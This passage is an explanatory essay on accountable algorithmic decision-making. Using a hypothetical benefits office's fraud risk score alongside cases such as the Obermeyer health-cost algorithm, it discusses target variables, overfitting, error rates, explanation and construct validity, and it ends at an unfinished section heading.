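# Accountable algorithmic decision-making: what decision-makers must be able to question about the data, the fitting process and the model

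## The parts of an algorithmic analysis and who answers for the decision

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computed results to make decisions about people, or to inform the officials and professionals who make them. Lenders use credit scores, police forces use maps of predicted crime, and American courts use estimates of whether a defendant will reoffend. Busuioc (2020) observed in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that public bodies mostly use algorithms to inform an official, who then decides. Algorithmic decision-making is accountable when an identifiable person or body has to explain and justify relying on the computed result.

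Algorithmic evidence is a computed score, prediction, ranking or statistical finding used as a reason for a decision. The decision-maker is the person or body that acts on this evidence and answers for the decision. The affected person is the person the decision is about.

Organisations automate these decisions in different ways. An agency may translate its existing eligibility rules into software. A school may train software on teachers' past marks to grade essays roughly as the teachers would. Or an organisation may search its past records for patterns that predict some outcome, and base its decisions on the predictions. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, calls this last approach "predictive optimization". Officials who write rules by hand debate how much each criterion should count, whereas those who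 use predictive optimization mainly debate which outcome to predict and let the data determine the weights.

### A benefits office and its risk score

A hypothetical benefits office has 20,000 claims, 400 of which are wrongful, meaning that the claimant is not entitled to the money. The office uses a risk score bought from a software company to flag the 1,000 claims with the highest scores, and 200 of those are wrongful.

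Real agencies do much the same. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official British record, describes a machine-learning classifier that assesses the risk of requests for advance payments before they are paid. The department has used such a model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, states that the department uses no model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial in which a model identifies claims for review and staff make all the decisions. The written answer also puts benefit fraud at 2.2%, close to the invented office's 2%, but does not specify whether that is a share of claims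 or of money.

### From purpose to decision

The office's purpose is to stop paying people who are not entitled without holding up the money of people who are. A computer cannot fit a rule to a purpose in that form, so somebody has to pick a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will predict. Suppose the software company picked whether past investigations found payments to be wrongful. That is close to what the office cares about, but it covers only what investigators detected. Similarly, a model that predicts arrests does not quite predict crime, because many crimes never lead to an arrest.

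The data are the company's records of past claims. Each record has features, which are facts on file such as the size of the claim and how long it has run, and a label, which is the value of the target variable for that claim. The fitting process is everything the company does to get from these records to a chosen model. The company cleans the data, leaves some records out, splits the rest, tunes and compares candidate models, and selects one.

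The model is a fixed rule that turns the features of a new claim into an output, in this case a score. Someone must set a threshold, the score at which a claim gets flagged, and a caseworker must then decide what to do about the flagged claim, which could mean making a phone call or suspending a payment.

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe the process more broadly. It starts with commissioning, when an organisation defines its problem, assesses the likely impact and buys a system, all before anyone collects data. It continues past the decision to its consequences, and then to audit and disclosure. They include these stages because, when a decision goes wrong, the fault often lies outside the model, in how someone used it or in an assumption nobody checked. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*,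 adds that accounting for one phase requires accounting for the earlier ones. An organisation that has to account for using a risk profile must also explain how it built the profile, which requires explaining where the data came from.

### Training data, test data and overfitting

The software company wants a model that works on new claims. The easiest measure is how well the model reproduces the labels of the claims used to fit it, but this measure is misleading. Boston University's course page *Generalization* shows why with ten points scattered around a smooth curve. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten points exactly, so its error on them is zero, but it swings wildly between them. On new points from the same source, a much simpler cubic curve did best. The ten-coefficient polynomial overfits, which means it fits the random variation in its examples as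 well as the pattern.

Developers guard against this by fitting the model on training data and measuring it on test data held back from the fitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. To choose among several candidate models, developers need a third portion, validation data. The model that scores best on the validation data does so partly by luck, so that score is too flattering to report. In a simulation on the Boston University page, an analyst tries variants of a model on the same six test points and keeps whichever scores best. After twenty variants, the analyst typically reports an error smaller than the random noise in the data allows any model to achieve.

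The EU's AI Act makes the same division. Its definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, separate training, validation and testing data and reserve testing data for an "independent evaluation" before a system goes on the market.

Even a properly run test predicts future performance only if future cases resemble past ones, and they may not in a new year or a new population of claimants.

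### Counting the errors

Every claim in the invented office falls into one of four groups.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful claims | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Proper claims | 800 | 18,800 | 19,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

The 800 flagged proper claims are false positives, and the 200 unflagged wrongful claims are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Recall is the share of wrongful claims that the flags catch, here 200 out of 400, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all claims that fall on the correct side of the threshold, here 19,000 (200 plus 18,800) out of 20,000, or 95%.

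That 95% accuracy is lower than the office would achieve with no score at all if it flagged nobody. Because wrongful claims are rare, it would be wrong only about the 400 wrongful claims and right about the other 19,600, for an accuracy of 98%.

The same thing happens with real data. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Classification Models*, a Stanford lecture, used 59,054 card transactions, of which 2,119 were fraudulent. Calling every transaction normal gives an accuracy of 96.4%, and a working classifier reached 96.8% on held-out data. Its precision on fraud was 83.5% and its recall was only 28.1%. Sun computed both of these figures on the training data, so they probably overstate the classifier's performance.

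So accuracy is close to useless here, but the office's score still helps find wrongful claims. The 1,000 flagged claims contain 200 wrongful ones, while a caseworker who drew 1,000 claims at random would expect to find 20. However, four out of five flags fall on people who are entitled to their money. The software company could truthfully describe the same result as a false positive rate of about 4%, because 800 is roughly 4% of the 19,600 proper claims. Only 20% of the flags are correct, but someone who hears "4% false positives" could wrongly conclude that 96% are.

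Lowering the threshold flags more claims, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. If the office flagged all 20,000 claims, recall would be 100% and precision 2%. The right threshold depends on how bad false negatives and false positives are. For rare outcomes such as tax evasion or terrorism, de Laat recommends a performance measure that gives false negatives more weight. That advice may not suit a benefits office, where a false positive could be a family that cannot pay its rent. The office has to decide how many such families one recovered overpayment is worth, because this cannot be determined statistically. If it accepts the threshold that came with the software, it leaves that decision to the vendor.

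A real office that investigates only flagged claims would also lack the half of the table that covers unflagged claims, because it finds out whether a claim is wrongful by investigating it. It can calculate precision from the claims it investigated, but it has to estimate recall because it doesn't know how many wrongful claims it missed.

### Who gives the account, and to whom

Each flag involves several parties. The developer builds the model and is also the vendor here, because the office bought its score. The office is the decision-maker. The caseworker who opens a flagged claim is a reviewer, someone who checks a result before the office acts on it or after a claimant objects. An auditor examines the whole system and should be independent of the people who run it. The claimant is the affected person.

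The AI Act and Cobbe and colleagues divide the work a little differently. Under the AI Act, the software company would be a "provider", which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the office would be a "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority. Cobbe and colleagues divide the office itself into managers, who decide to have a system and specify it, and users, who produce decisions with it. Separating managers from users matters because a caseworker who had no say in the purchase is badly placed to defend it.

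The office owes more than openness. The usual starting point is Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about European government on which Busuioc and Cobbe and colleagues both build. Bovens treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing error rates makes an office transparent, but doesn't mean that anyone in particular has questioned it. If the office answers questions without any risk of consequences, it is, in Bovens's terms, only providing information. The consequences may be informal and need not come from the forum. For example, an ombudsman often has no power to enforce a finding, but parliament can put pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta,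 which let four barons take a complaint to the king and claim redress, and let a body of twenty-five enforce the charter against him.

A public body usually faces several forums at once. A court will ask whether the benefits office followed the law, an auditor whether the score saves money, a parliamentary committee whether the policy is defensible. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that a useful account of an algorithmic system therefore depends on who is asking, and that a technical description of the model may not answer any of these questions.

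The model cannot be the actor. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses AI systems that carry out research, explains that such a system cannot lose a job or a professional licence, accept legal liability or compensate anyone it harms. Kun describes AI itself as an agent that escapes questioning, but proposes that the forum question a "responsible party", such as the developer. Deciding which people should answer is harder. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Software makes the problem worse because the decision can look as though nobody made it. Courts and auditors often respond by holding the organisation as a whole to account. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* instead divides responsibility according to who controlled the action, who knew or should have known of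 the risk, who could have prevented the harm and who had a formal duty. It warns against placing all the responsibility on the person who took the final step.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that accountability rests on an unstated assumption that whoever explains a system also controls it. That assumption fails in the invented office, which buys its score from a vendor. The office owes the claimant an explanation, but the vendor chose the target variable, holds the training data and may change the model in its next update. The office still chose to rely on the score, and it stops the payment.

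Suppose a caseworker is reviewing one of the 1,000 flagged claims. If the overall figures apply to this claim, there is a one in five chance that it is wrongful. Suspending the payment may save public money, but it may also leave an innocent person without an income. If the claimant appeals, the office will have to justify its decision, and citing a high score will only lead the tribunal to ask where the score came from. What would the office need to ask the vendor, and itself, before acting on the flag?

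## Why a good result is not enough to justify relying on a model

Suppose the benefits office asks the vendor why it should trust the score, and the vendor sends a test report. On past claims that the vendor had not used to fit the model, one flag in five was correct, and the flags caught half of the wrongful claims. The vendor also hands over the model, which is simple enough that anyone in the office can see how many points each feature adds. Is knowing how the score works and how well it did in the test enough to justify stopping somebody's payments?

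*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) gives reasons to think that a good result is not enough to justify relying on a model. The article is mainly about lending and hiring by American companies, but its argument applies just as well to a public office that buys a score.

### Rules that people can read but not judge

People who complain that they cannot understand a model may mean either of two things. One is that the model is inscrutable, meaning that its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that nobody can follow them. Selbst and Barocas's minimum test is whether a person can work out in their head what the model would do with a given case. This is easier when the model has few inputs and when changing an input moves the output in one direction, without sudden jumps. Large neural networks, which combine very many inputs through layers of calculation,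 fail this test badly.

A model is nonintuitive when people can follow its rules but cannot think of a sensible reason for them. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A hiring rule based on this finding would be easy to follow, but it isn't obvious why a browser should matter. An executive at the company involved suggested that installing one shows that someone is an informed consumer who makes active choices. That may be true, but the executive came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

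Making a complicated model readable addresses its inscrutability, though not every method is faithful to the model. It does not address nonintuitiveness. Selbst and Barocas describe an American credit scorecard from around 1980 that gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had been there for between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 if they had stayed up to about three and a half years. Applicants did not get 39 points again until they had stayed for seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas use the scorecard to show how hard it can be to explain a scoring system to an applicant. But an applicant who understood every line would still not know whether people who have just moved are safer borrowers or whether the lender had used data from an unusual set of customers.

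Most people who want to see a model's rules want to know whether the rules are defensible. Selbst and Barocas argue that a description of the rules cannot settle this, so people fall back on intuition, usually without noticing. Intuition sometimes works well. A research team led by Rich Caruana built a model to predict complications in pneumonia patients, and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little medicine can see that something is wrong. Asthmatic patients had gone to hospital earlier and received faster, more intensive treatment, so they had done better than other patients despite being in more danger.

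Selbst and Barocas then suppose that the model had linked skin cancer to the risk instead. A doctor would have had no ready explanation for the link, so either dismissing it as a quirk of the data or accepting it would have been a guess.

People are also easily satisfied by explanations that seem intuitive. Another research team examined a classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and found that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. The obvious explanation is that wolves tend to live in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They took this as a sign that the opposite explanation would have convinced them just as well.

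People who judge a model's rules by intuition must decide what to do with rules that seem strange. In Selbst and Barocas's examples, computer scientists keep a strange rule unless it is obviously wrong, while some legal scholars would discard it unless it is obviously right, at least where it disadvantages a protected group. Neither policy involves finding out whether the rule is any good. This is a serious gap because much of the value of machine learning comes from finding patterns people would not have thought of.

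### "Why are these the rules?"

Selbst and Barocas propose asking directly why the rules are what they are. "Because that is the pattern in the data" is only the start of an answer, since people chose the data, the target variable and much else. They conclude that an evaluator needs to know at least the values and constraints behind how the developers framed the problem, how those values and constraints shaped the model, and how the model's outputs inform final decisions.

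They illustrate this with credit scoring. A lender might want every loan repaid, to make as much profit as possible, or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. It is also constrained by how many skilled people it can hire, how much data it can afford to collect, and competition. Banks first took up credit scores because scoring was cheaper than working with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid. A lender that went back to the old practice would probably have to charge higher interest, and might go out of business.

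A lender's aims and limits shape its model. A lender that wants profit may choose expected profit per applicant as its target variable, while one that wants repayment may choose the likelihood of default. A lender that wants to reach overlooked applicants might also predict default, but pay for unusual sources of data because the usual ones contain little about them. Each lender could truthfully report that its model predicts its target well. Someone reading a conventional lender's model would see which features it uses, but not that the lender had decided better data on poorer applicants cost too much.

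You can't tell from a model's accuracy how its predictions will be used. Lenders can do very different things with the same prediction. One might automatically reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%. A credit union that knows its members might send everyone between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A predatory lender might use the predictions to find people with few alternatives and charge them far more than their risk warrants. Police can also use predictions in different ways. In Chicago, they used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. According to Selbst and Barocas, the city sought funding for the scheme by promising these people more social services, but in the end only put them under surveillance.

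Answers about how a model was built can also help justify relying on it. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender that scores applicants partly on social media data and rejects Black applicants disproportionately. Some of them sue, and the lender has to show a business need for the model. Its engineer cannot explain why the social media data predict default, only that they do. If the court insists on an intuitive connection, the lender loses. But suppose the team had recorded that it built the model with and without those data, and that including them reduced the racial disparity. That is a good reason to include them, and nobody could have discovered it by examining the finished model.

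Selbst and Barocas accept that records will not settle every such case. They think a court would have to weigh the facts if the lender instead gave the excuse that more intuitive features were too expensive to measure. They also accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with full documentation.

### What officials need to have explained

Cobbe and colleagues trace many faults to purposes and assumptions outside the model. They also object that explanations of models often leave the affected person to understand the system and find the mistake, even though that person usually had no real choice about being scored. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations could also shift blame. If a company gives people an explanation for every decision, others may assume that those people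 had some control over the outcome. Lima and colleagues argue that this could happen but do not measure how often it does.

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* looks instead at the people who run the system. In large decision systems, agenda setters decide what the system is for, rulemakers turn those goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to cases. In the invented office, ministers and parliament set the agenda, managers and the vendor make the rules, and caseworkers adjudicate. Ministers need explanations that let them check whether the criteria serve their goals and whether anyone was careless or biased in drawing them up. Few people know both benefits law and machine learning, so managers and the vendor's data scientists need to explain things to each other, though confidentiality agreements can prevent this.

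Caseworkers need to know when to depart from the score. Strandburg notes that an American court can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit for drivers without knowing why the limit is where it is. But a judge who may depart from a recommended sentence needs to know the basis for the recommendation to decide sensibly whether to do so. A caseworker with a flagged claim is in the judge's position. If the claimant has just come out of hospital, the caseworker needs to know whether the score already reflects that.

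Much of what these people need is easy to explain even when the model is inscrutable. Strandburg points out that only the calculation from the features to the output is hard to explain. An office can say in ordinary language which parts of the decision it has automated, what the target variable stands for, which features the model uses, and how caseworkers should combine the score with everything else they know. It can also record where the training data came from and how the developers tested the model. The complexity of neural networks does not justify a vendor's refusal to provide any of this information.

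But Strandburg does not think that such information fully makes up for an unreadable model. People can read a written rule, imagine awkward cases and work out how the rule would apply to them. In the pneumonia project, the team had a neural network that did very well in validation and a less accurate model that people could read. They could have worked out from the way hospitals treat asthma that the data would be misleading, but they noticed only when they read the simpler model. They could not tell what similar mistakes the neural network might contain. So an office that can read its model should do so, however well the vendor answers questions about the process.

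### The argument as premises

The case for asking about the process can be written as a short argument.

1. A decision-maker needs a justification for relying on algorithmic evidence.
2. A performance figure provides that justification only if somebody produced it soundly.
3. Neither the model nor its outputs show how anybody produced the figure.

It follows that a decision-maker who relies on a performance figure needs to know something about how it came about.

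Relying on a model clearly needs justification when a decision can deprive someone of their income. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, traces the worry about opaque systems to the ordinary practice of asking people to justify what they do. Someone who asks why a bank refused them a credit card wants a reason, not a causal history of the computation. Müller adds that nobody is asking for complete transparency, and that the demand for justification rises with the stakes, from relaxed in much of everyday life to strict in a courtroom. The need for justification does not settle who must have it, though. A doctor can rely on a blood test without knowing the chemistry because the laboratory staff do.

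The premise about performance figures also looks right, but "soundly" has to mean more than "carefully". Carelessness can spoil a figure, as it did for the simulated analyst who kept the best of twenty models on the same test points, but even a correct figure can fail to support the conclusion people draw from it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with the labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what chance would give.

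That check was sensible, since it suggests that the network had not simply memorised the photographs. But it shows only that the two groups of photographs differed systematically. It cannot show that the difference was related to a disposition to commit crimes. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on what the law prohibits, among many other things a camera does not capture. Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang had no justification for calling anyone a criminal from their facial features, however accurately the network sorted the photographs.

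A knowledgeable reader can sometimes work back from a strange rule in a model to a fault in the data, so it is too strong to claim that models and outputs do not show how a figure came about. The odd rule about asthma reflected how hospitals had treated their patients, and the rule about snow reflected which photographs somebody had collected. But the fault has to leave a trace that somebody recognises. If a developer reused the test data twenty times, the finished model would look no different.

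The argument also has a gap that defenders of proven reliability can exploit. The office could test the score on its own claims instead of accepting the vendor's figure, and it would then know how the new figure came about because its own staff had produced it. The premises therefore show only that the office needs to know how somebody tested the model, not how the vendor built it.

### Reliability without transparency

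Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people are justified in trusting their eyesight even if they know nothing about the retina. Durán's computational reliabilism applies the idea to algorithms. Under it, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. The person doesn't have to trace how the algorithm's inner workings produced the output.

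Durán proposes judging an algorithm's reliability by three types of indicators. Technical indicators include error rates, validation, and how the developers collected and curated the data. Indicators of scientific practice include whether the algorithm's categories fit established knowledge and whether people with the right expertise took part. Social indicators include debate among researchers and attempts to replicate results. No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán admits that the theory does not yet explain how to weigh indicators that conflict.

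The face classifier did well on several technical indicators but had almost no connection with what is known about crime. Durán's example of outright unreliability is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses. Its makers tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop a software fault from causing a catastrophe. An algorithm can also be reliable in one place but not another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis.

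Almost all of these indicators are facts about the process. To find out how developers curated the data, whom they consulted or how thoroughly they tested the software, somebody has to ask them or read their records. Durán calls the theory externalist because the indicators lie outside the algorithm. Evaluators can use them instead of opening up the model, but they still have to ask how people made and tested it. Durán warns that developers can fairly easily "manufacture" high accuracy by selecting the data and adjusting the settings, unless professional and scientific standards stop them. This warning is consistent with Selbst and Barocas's view. They disagree with Durán mainly about whether an evaluator must also understand the model, which they consider necessary and Durán does not.

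An office that relies on a good score without being able to show that it is good has been lucky in its choice of vendor, and it still cannot give the claimant the account it owes. A stricter reliabilist might reply that nobody needs to know about the indicators, because the office is justified in believing the score if it is in fact reliable. That position is respectable in epistemology, but it would not help the office at a tribunal.

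In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that in a field like medicine, where theories about why treatments work are often incomplete or wrong, explaining how a result comes about can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy. London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium treats bipolar disorder is still uncertain. A doctor who chose a less accurate diagnostic tool because it came with a pleasing explanation might harm patients.

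Doctors can trust a drug whose mechanism nobody understands because researchers have tested it in trials. This is a strong argument against insisting that a model's rules be intuitive, but a much weaker one against asking about the process that produced the model. A trial is persuasive because of how researchers ran it, so readers want to know how they assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported every outcome. Few doctors would accept a trial result from a company that kept its methods secret.

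### Are people any more transparent?

Another objection is that critics expect more of machines than of people. Müller cites a 2019 paper in which Zerilli and colleagues argue that there is a double standard. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes similar criticisms that a right to explanation would require more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best science currently provides.

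In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli classifies human beings alongside the most complex machine-learning systems, as things whose operations nobody can follow step by step. Yet people routinely accept explanations from one another. If a judge gives a lenient sentence, it is usually enough to hear that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to encourage rehabilitation, without any account of what happened in the judge's brain. Zerilli argues that a similar explanation, in terms of beliefs and goals, will often be enough to assess an automated decision too, provided that it also tracks how the system actually behaves.

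The objection succeeds against anyone who demands a complete account of a model's inner workings, but Strandburg has a good reply to those who would use it to avoid giving reasons at all. The law makes officials give reasons precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to bias and error. It does not assume that those reasons accurately report what the officials were thinking. An American agency that makes a regulation generally has to publish a draft, cite the important data behind it, respond to major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. Writing this down for hostile readers tends to expose weak reasoning, and a court can examine the record afterwards. An agency that bought a score and could cite only its error rate would be offering far less justification than this, so treating it equally would mean asking it for more.

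### Who has to ask

Neither a caseworker with a pile of flagged claims nor a claimant can investigate the vendor's training data, and Huang and Grote argue that neither should have to. In their view, justifying the use of a model requires a division of labour. Experts produce the justification by documenting, validating and auditing the model and monitoring it in use. Everyone else is entitled to assurance that the experts have done this to a proper standard, much as the public relies on scientists without repeating their experiments. The burden of proof falls on developers and decision-makers. Huang and Grote treat contesting a single decision separately, because an affected person needs information about their own case that a layperson can use.

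This is probably the only way a justification could reach a caseworker in practice, but it still requires somebody to ask about the process, and it matters a great deal who asks. In the invented office, the only experts who have seen the training data work for the company that sells the score. If the office accepts their assurance, it is again relying on the vendor's test report. It needs somebody of its own who understands the answers and can advise against buying. Strandburg suggests that larger public bodies hire a data scientist for this purpose and that smaller ones share the cost. She also argues that public bodies should refuse to sign confidentiality agreements that cover the sources of the training data or the validation results.

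### When testing the results is enough

Huang and Grote describe when a test alone can establish that a model is reliable. If the test set is large enough and future cases are statistically similar to the tested ones, the error rate in the test is a good guide to the error rate in use, whether or not anyone understands the model. By the same reasoning, it does not matter how the vendor built it. A model from a chaotic project that passes a sound, independent test will work as well as one from a tidier project with the same result. An office that ran such a test could skip many questions about how the vendor cleaned the data or tuned the model's settings.

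Such a test would take the benefits office a lot of work, because to estimate recall it would have to investigate claims that the score did not flag. If it picked 1,000 of the 19,000 unflagged claims at random, it should expect to find 10 or 11 wrongful ones, since about 1% of unflagged claims are wrongful, but by chance it could easily find as few as 5 or as many as 17. It would estimate that the score catches 68% of wrongful claims if it found 5, but only 38% if it found 17. Investigating 5,000 unflagged claims would narrow the likely range to about 45% to 57%, but the office would have to carry out 5,000 investigations into people whom nobody had any particular reason to suspect.

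Even a large test can mislead if using the model changes what happens to people. In the hospitals' records, asthmatic patients survived pneumonia more often than other patients because they were treated intensively. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, because the hospitals would have continued that treatment. The danger would have appeared only once doctors trusted the model and started sending asthmatic patients home. To detect it by testing alone, researchers would have had to test decisions made with the model, as in a clinical trial, and some patients might have died. Asking how the patients in the data had been treated was much safer.

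Outcome tests can replace questions about how a model was built when the correct answer is easy to obtain for every kind of case, mistakes during the test do little harm, and acting on the output does not change the outcome. Software that reads postcodes on envelopes comes close to meeting these conditions. A bail decision is far from meeting them, because a court that detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released. A benefits office is somewhere in between, since it can partly test its score but still has good reason to question the vendor.

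A test of accuracy also does not settle whether the office is using the score acceptably. Huang and Grote distinguish the epistemic justification for using a model, which concerns its reliability, from the moral justification, which concerns matters such as fairness and legitimacy. The predatory lender's predictions could pass any test of reliability. Similarly, the benefits office could confirm that one flag in five is correct and still have no right to suspend all 1,000 payments. Its test would also assume that investigators correctly identify wrongful claims, and the vendor's training labels rest on the same assumption.

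## Questions about the data and about what is being predicted

The vendor's test report compares the score with labels from past investigations, so every figure in it depends on those labels. If the labels are systematically wrong, a bigger test on the same records will repeat the mistake. The office therefore has to ask what the model predicts and where its examples came from before it asks about the modelling.

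Kanellopoulos (2018), in *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability*, asked a large financial institution how it gathered its data and labels, how it handled missing values, and what it filtered out and why. The institution had built an algorithm to sort its online banking customers by digital literacy, so that it could offer advanced functions to those who could use them. It had full control over the selection and quality of its data, but it had no labels because nobody had established which customers were digitally literate. It therefore could not tell whether the algorithm sorted anyone correctly.

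### What does the model predict?

Most developers have labels, but the labels record something other than what the decision is about. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for eight widely used systems, including these five.

| System | What the decision is about | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (American courts) | Risk if released before trial | Another arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
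| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Maltreatment of a child | Placement in foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| Navigate (universities) | Dropping out | Varies, for example graduation within four years |
| Upstart (loans) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether somebody assessed the person as at high risk |

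Some of these gaps are wider than others. Repayment is close to what a lender cares about, but foster care placement is partly decided by the same officials who will use the prediction, and the Facebook target is someone's opinion about a risk. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that developers often settle for whatever data they can easily get. Even perfect crime data might be the wrong target for a police force that wants to reduce crime, because the force would need to know where patrols deter people, and finding that out takes an experiment.

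In a good answer, the vendor names the recorded field, says who fills it in and over what period, explains how it differs from what the office cares about, and lists the other targets considered. One warning sign is that the vendor's brochure describes the output as "fraud risk" when the recorded field is "overpayment recorded", because some overpayments are the office's own mistakes.

### Construct validity

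Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied social scientists' methods to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). A construct is the thing somebody wants to measure, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the construct and nothing else. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into several tests, which the office could apply to its own target variable, whether past investigators found a payment wrongful.

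A measure has face validity if it looks plausible, and this one does. It has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else, but the findings here omit every wrongful claim that investigators missed. To test convergent validity, the office would check whether the findings agree with another measure of the same thing, such as the results of investigating a random sample. To test discriminant validity, it would check whether the findings also reflect something different, such as how closely staff watch certain claimants.

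Jacobs and Wallach also ask whether a measure predicts what it should, whether it fits what people already know about the construct, and what happens when people use it. The last question concerns consequential validity. For example, if the score decides which claims the office investigates, and those investigations supply the labels, then using the score changes the next set of labels.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

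A well-known example of a poorly chosen target variable comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to help choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims and excluded the patient's race.

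Outsiders rarely see how a commercial system works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the target variable and later medical records from a large academic hospital. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

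Yet the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the predictions against recorded costs would have found little sign of bias. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold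 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models in the same way to predict different targets: total cost, avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group in the total-cost model and 26.7% in the chronic-conditions model. The models performed similarly in most respects. The largest difference was in finding expensive patients, where the top 3% chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model.

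Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they corrected little of this disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, and 26.9% if the programme had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score. Caseworkers in a benefits office may likewise do little to make up for a poorly chosen prediction target.

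The usual account is that developers picked a bad proxy for need, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* raises the less charitable possibility that the health system simply wanted to save money. In that case the problem was the goal itself, since the target matched it. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice, because the programme was partly meant to reduce spending and an actuarial review had judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. An office would do well to write down its goal before it sees the vendor's target, because it is easy to adjust the goal afterwards to match.

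*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of construct validity would have passed the algorithm, because cost reliably measures how much care people use. This is a fair criticism of a test that checks only whether sicker people cost more, which they do. It is less fair to Jacobs and Wallach's broader approach, because comparing how ill Black and White patients are at the same predicted cost is also a test of validity. That comparison revealed the fault, but someone had to identify need as the construct and think of comparing the groups.

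Such comparisons may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested the AEquity method on the same choice between total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. With 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, AEquity could identify the target that minimised the bias. An office could ask for a check this small before signing a contract, though the check can only compare targets that somebody has recorded.

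### Who recorded the labels, and why?

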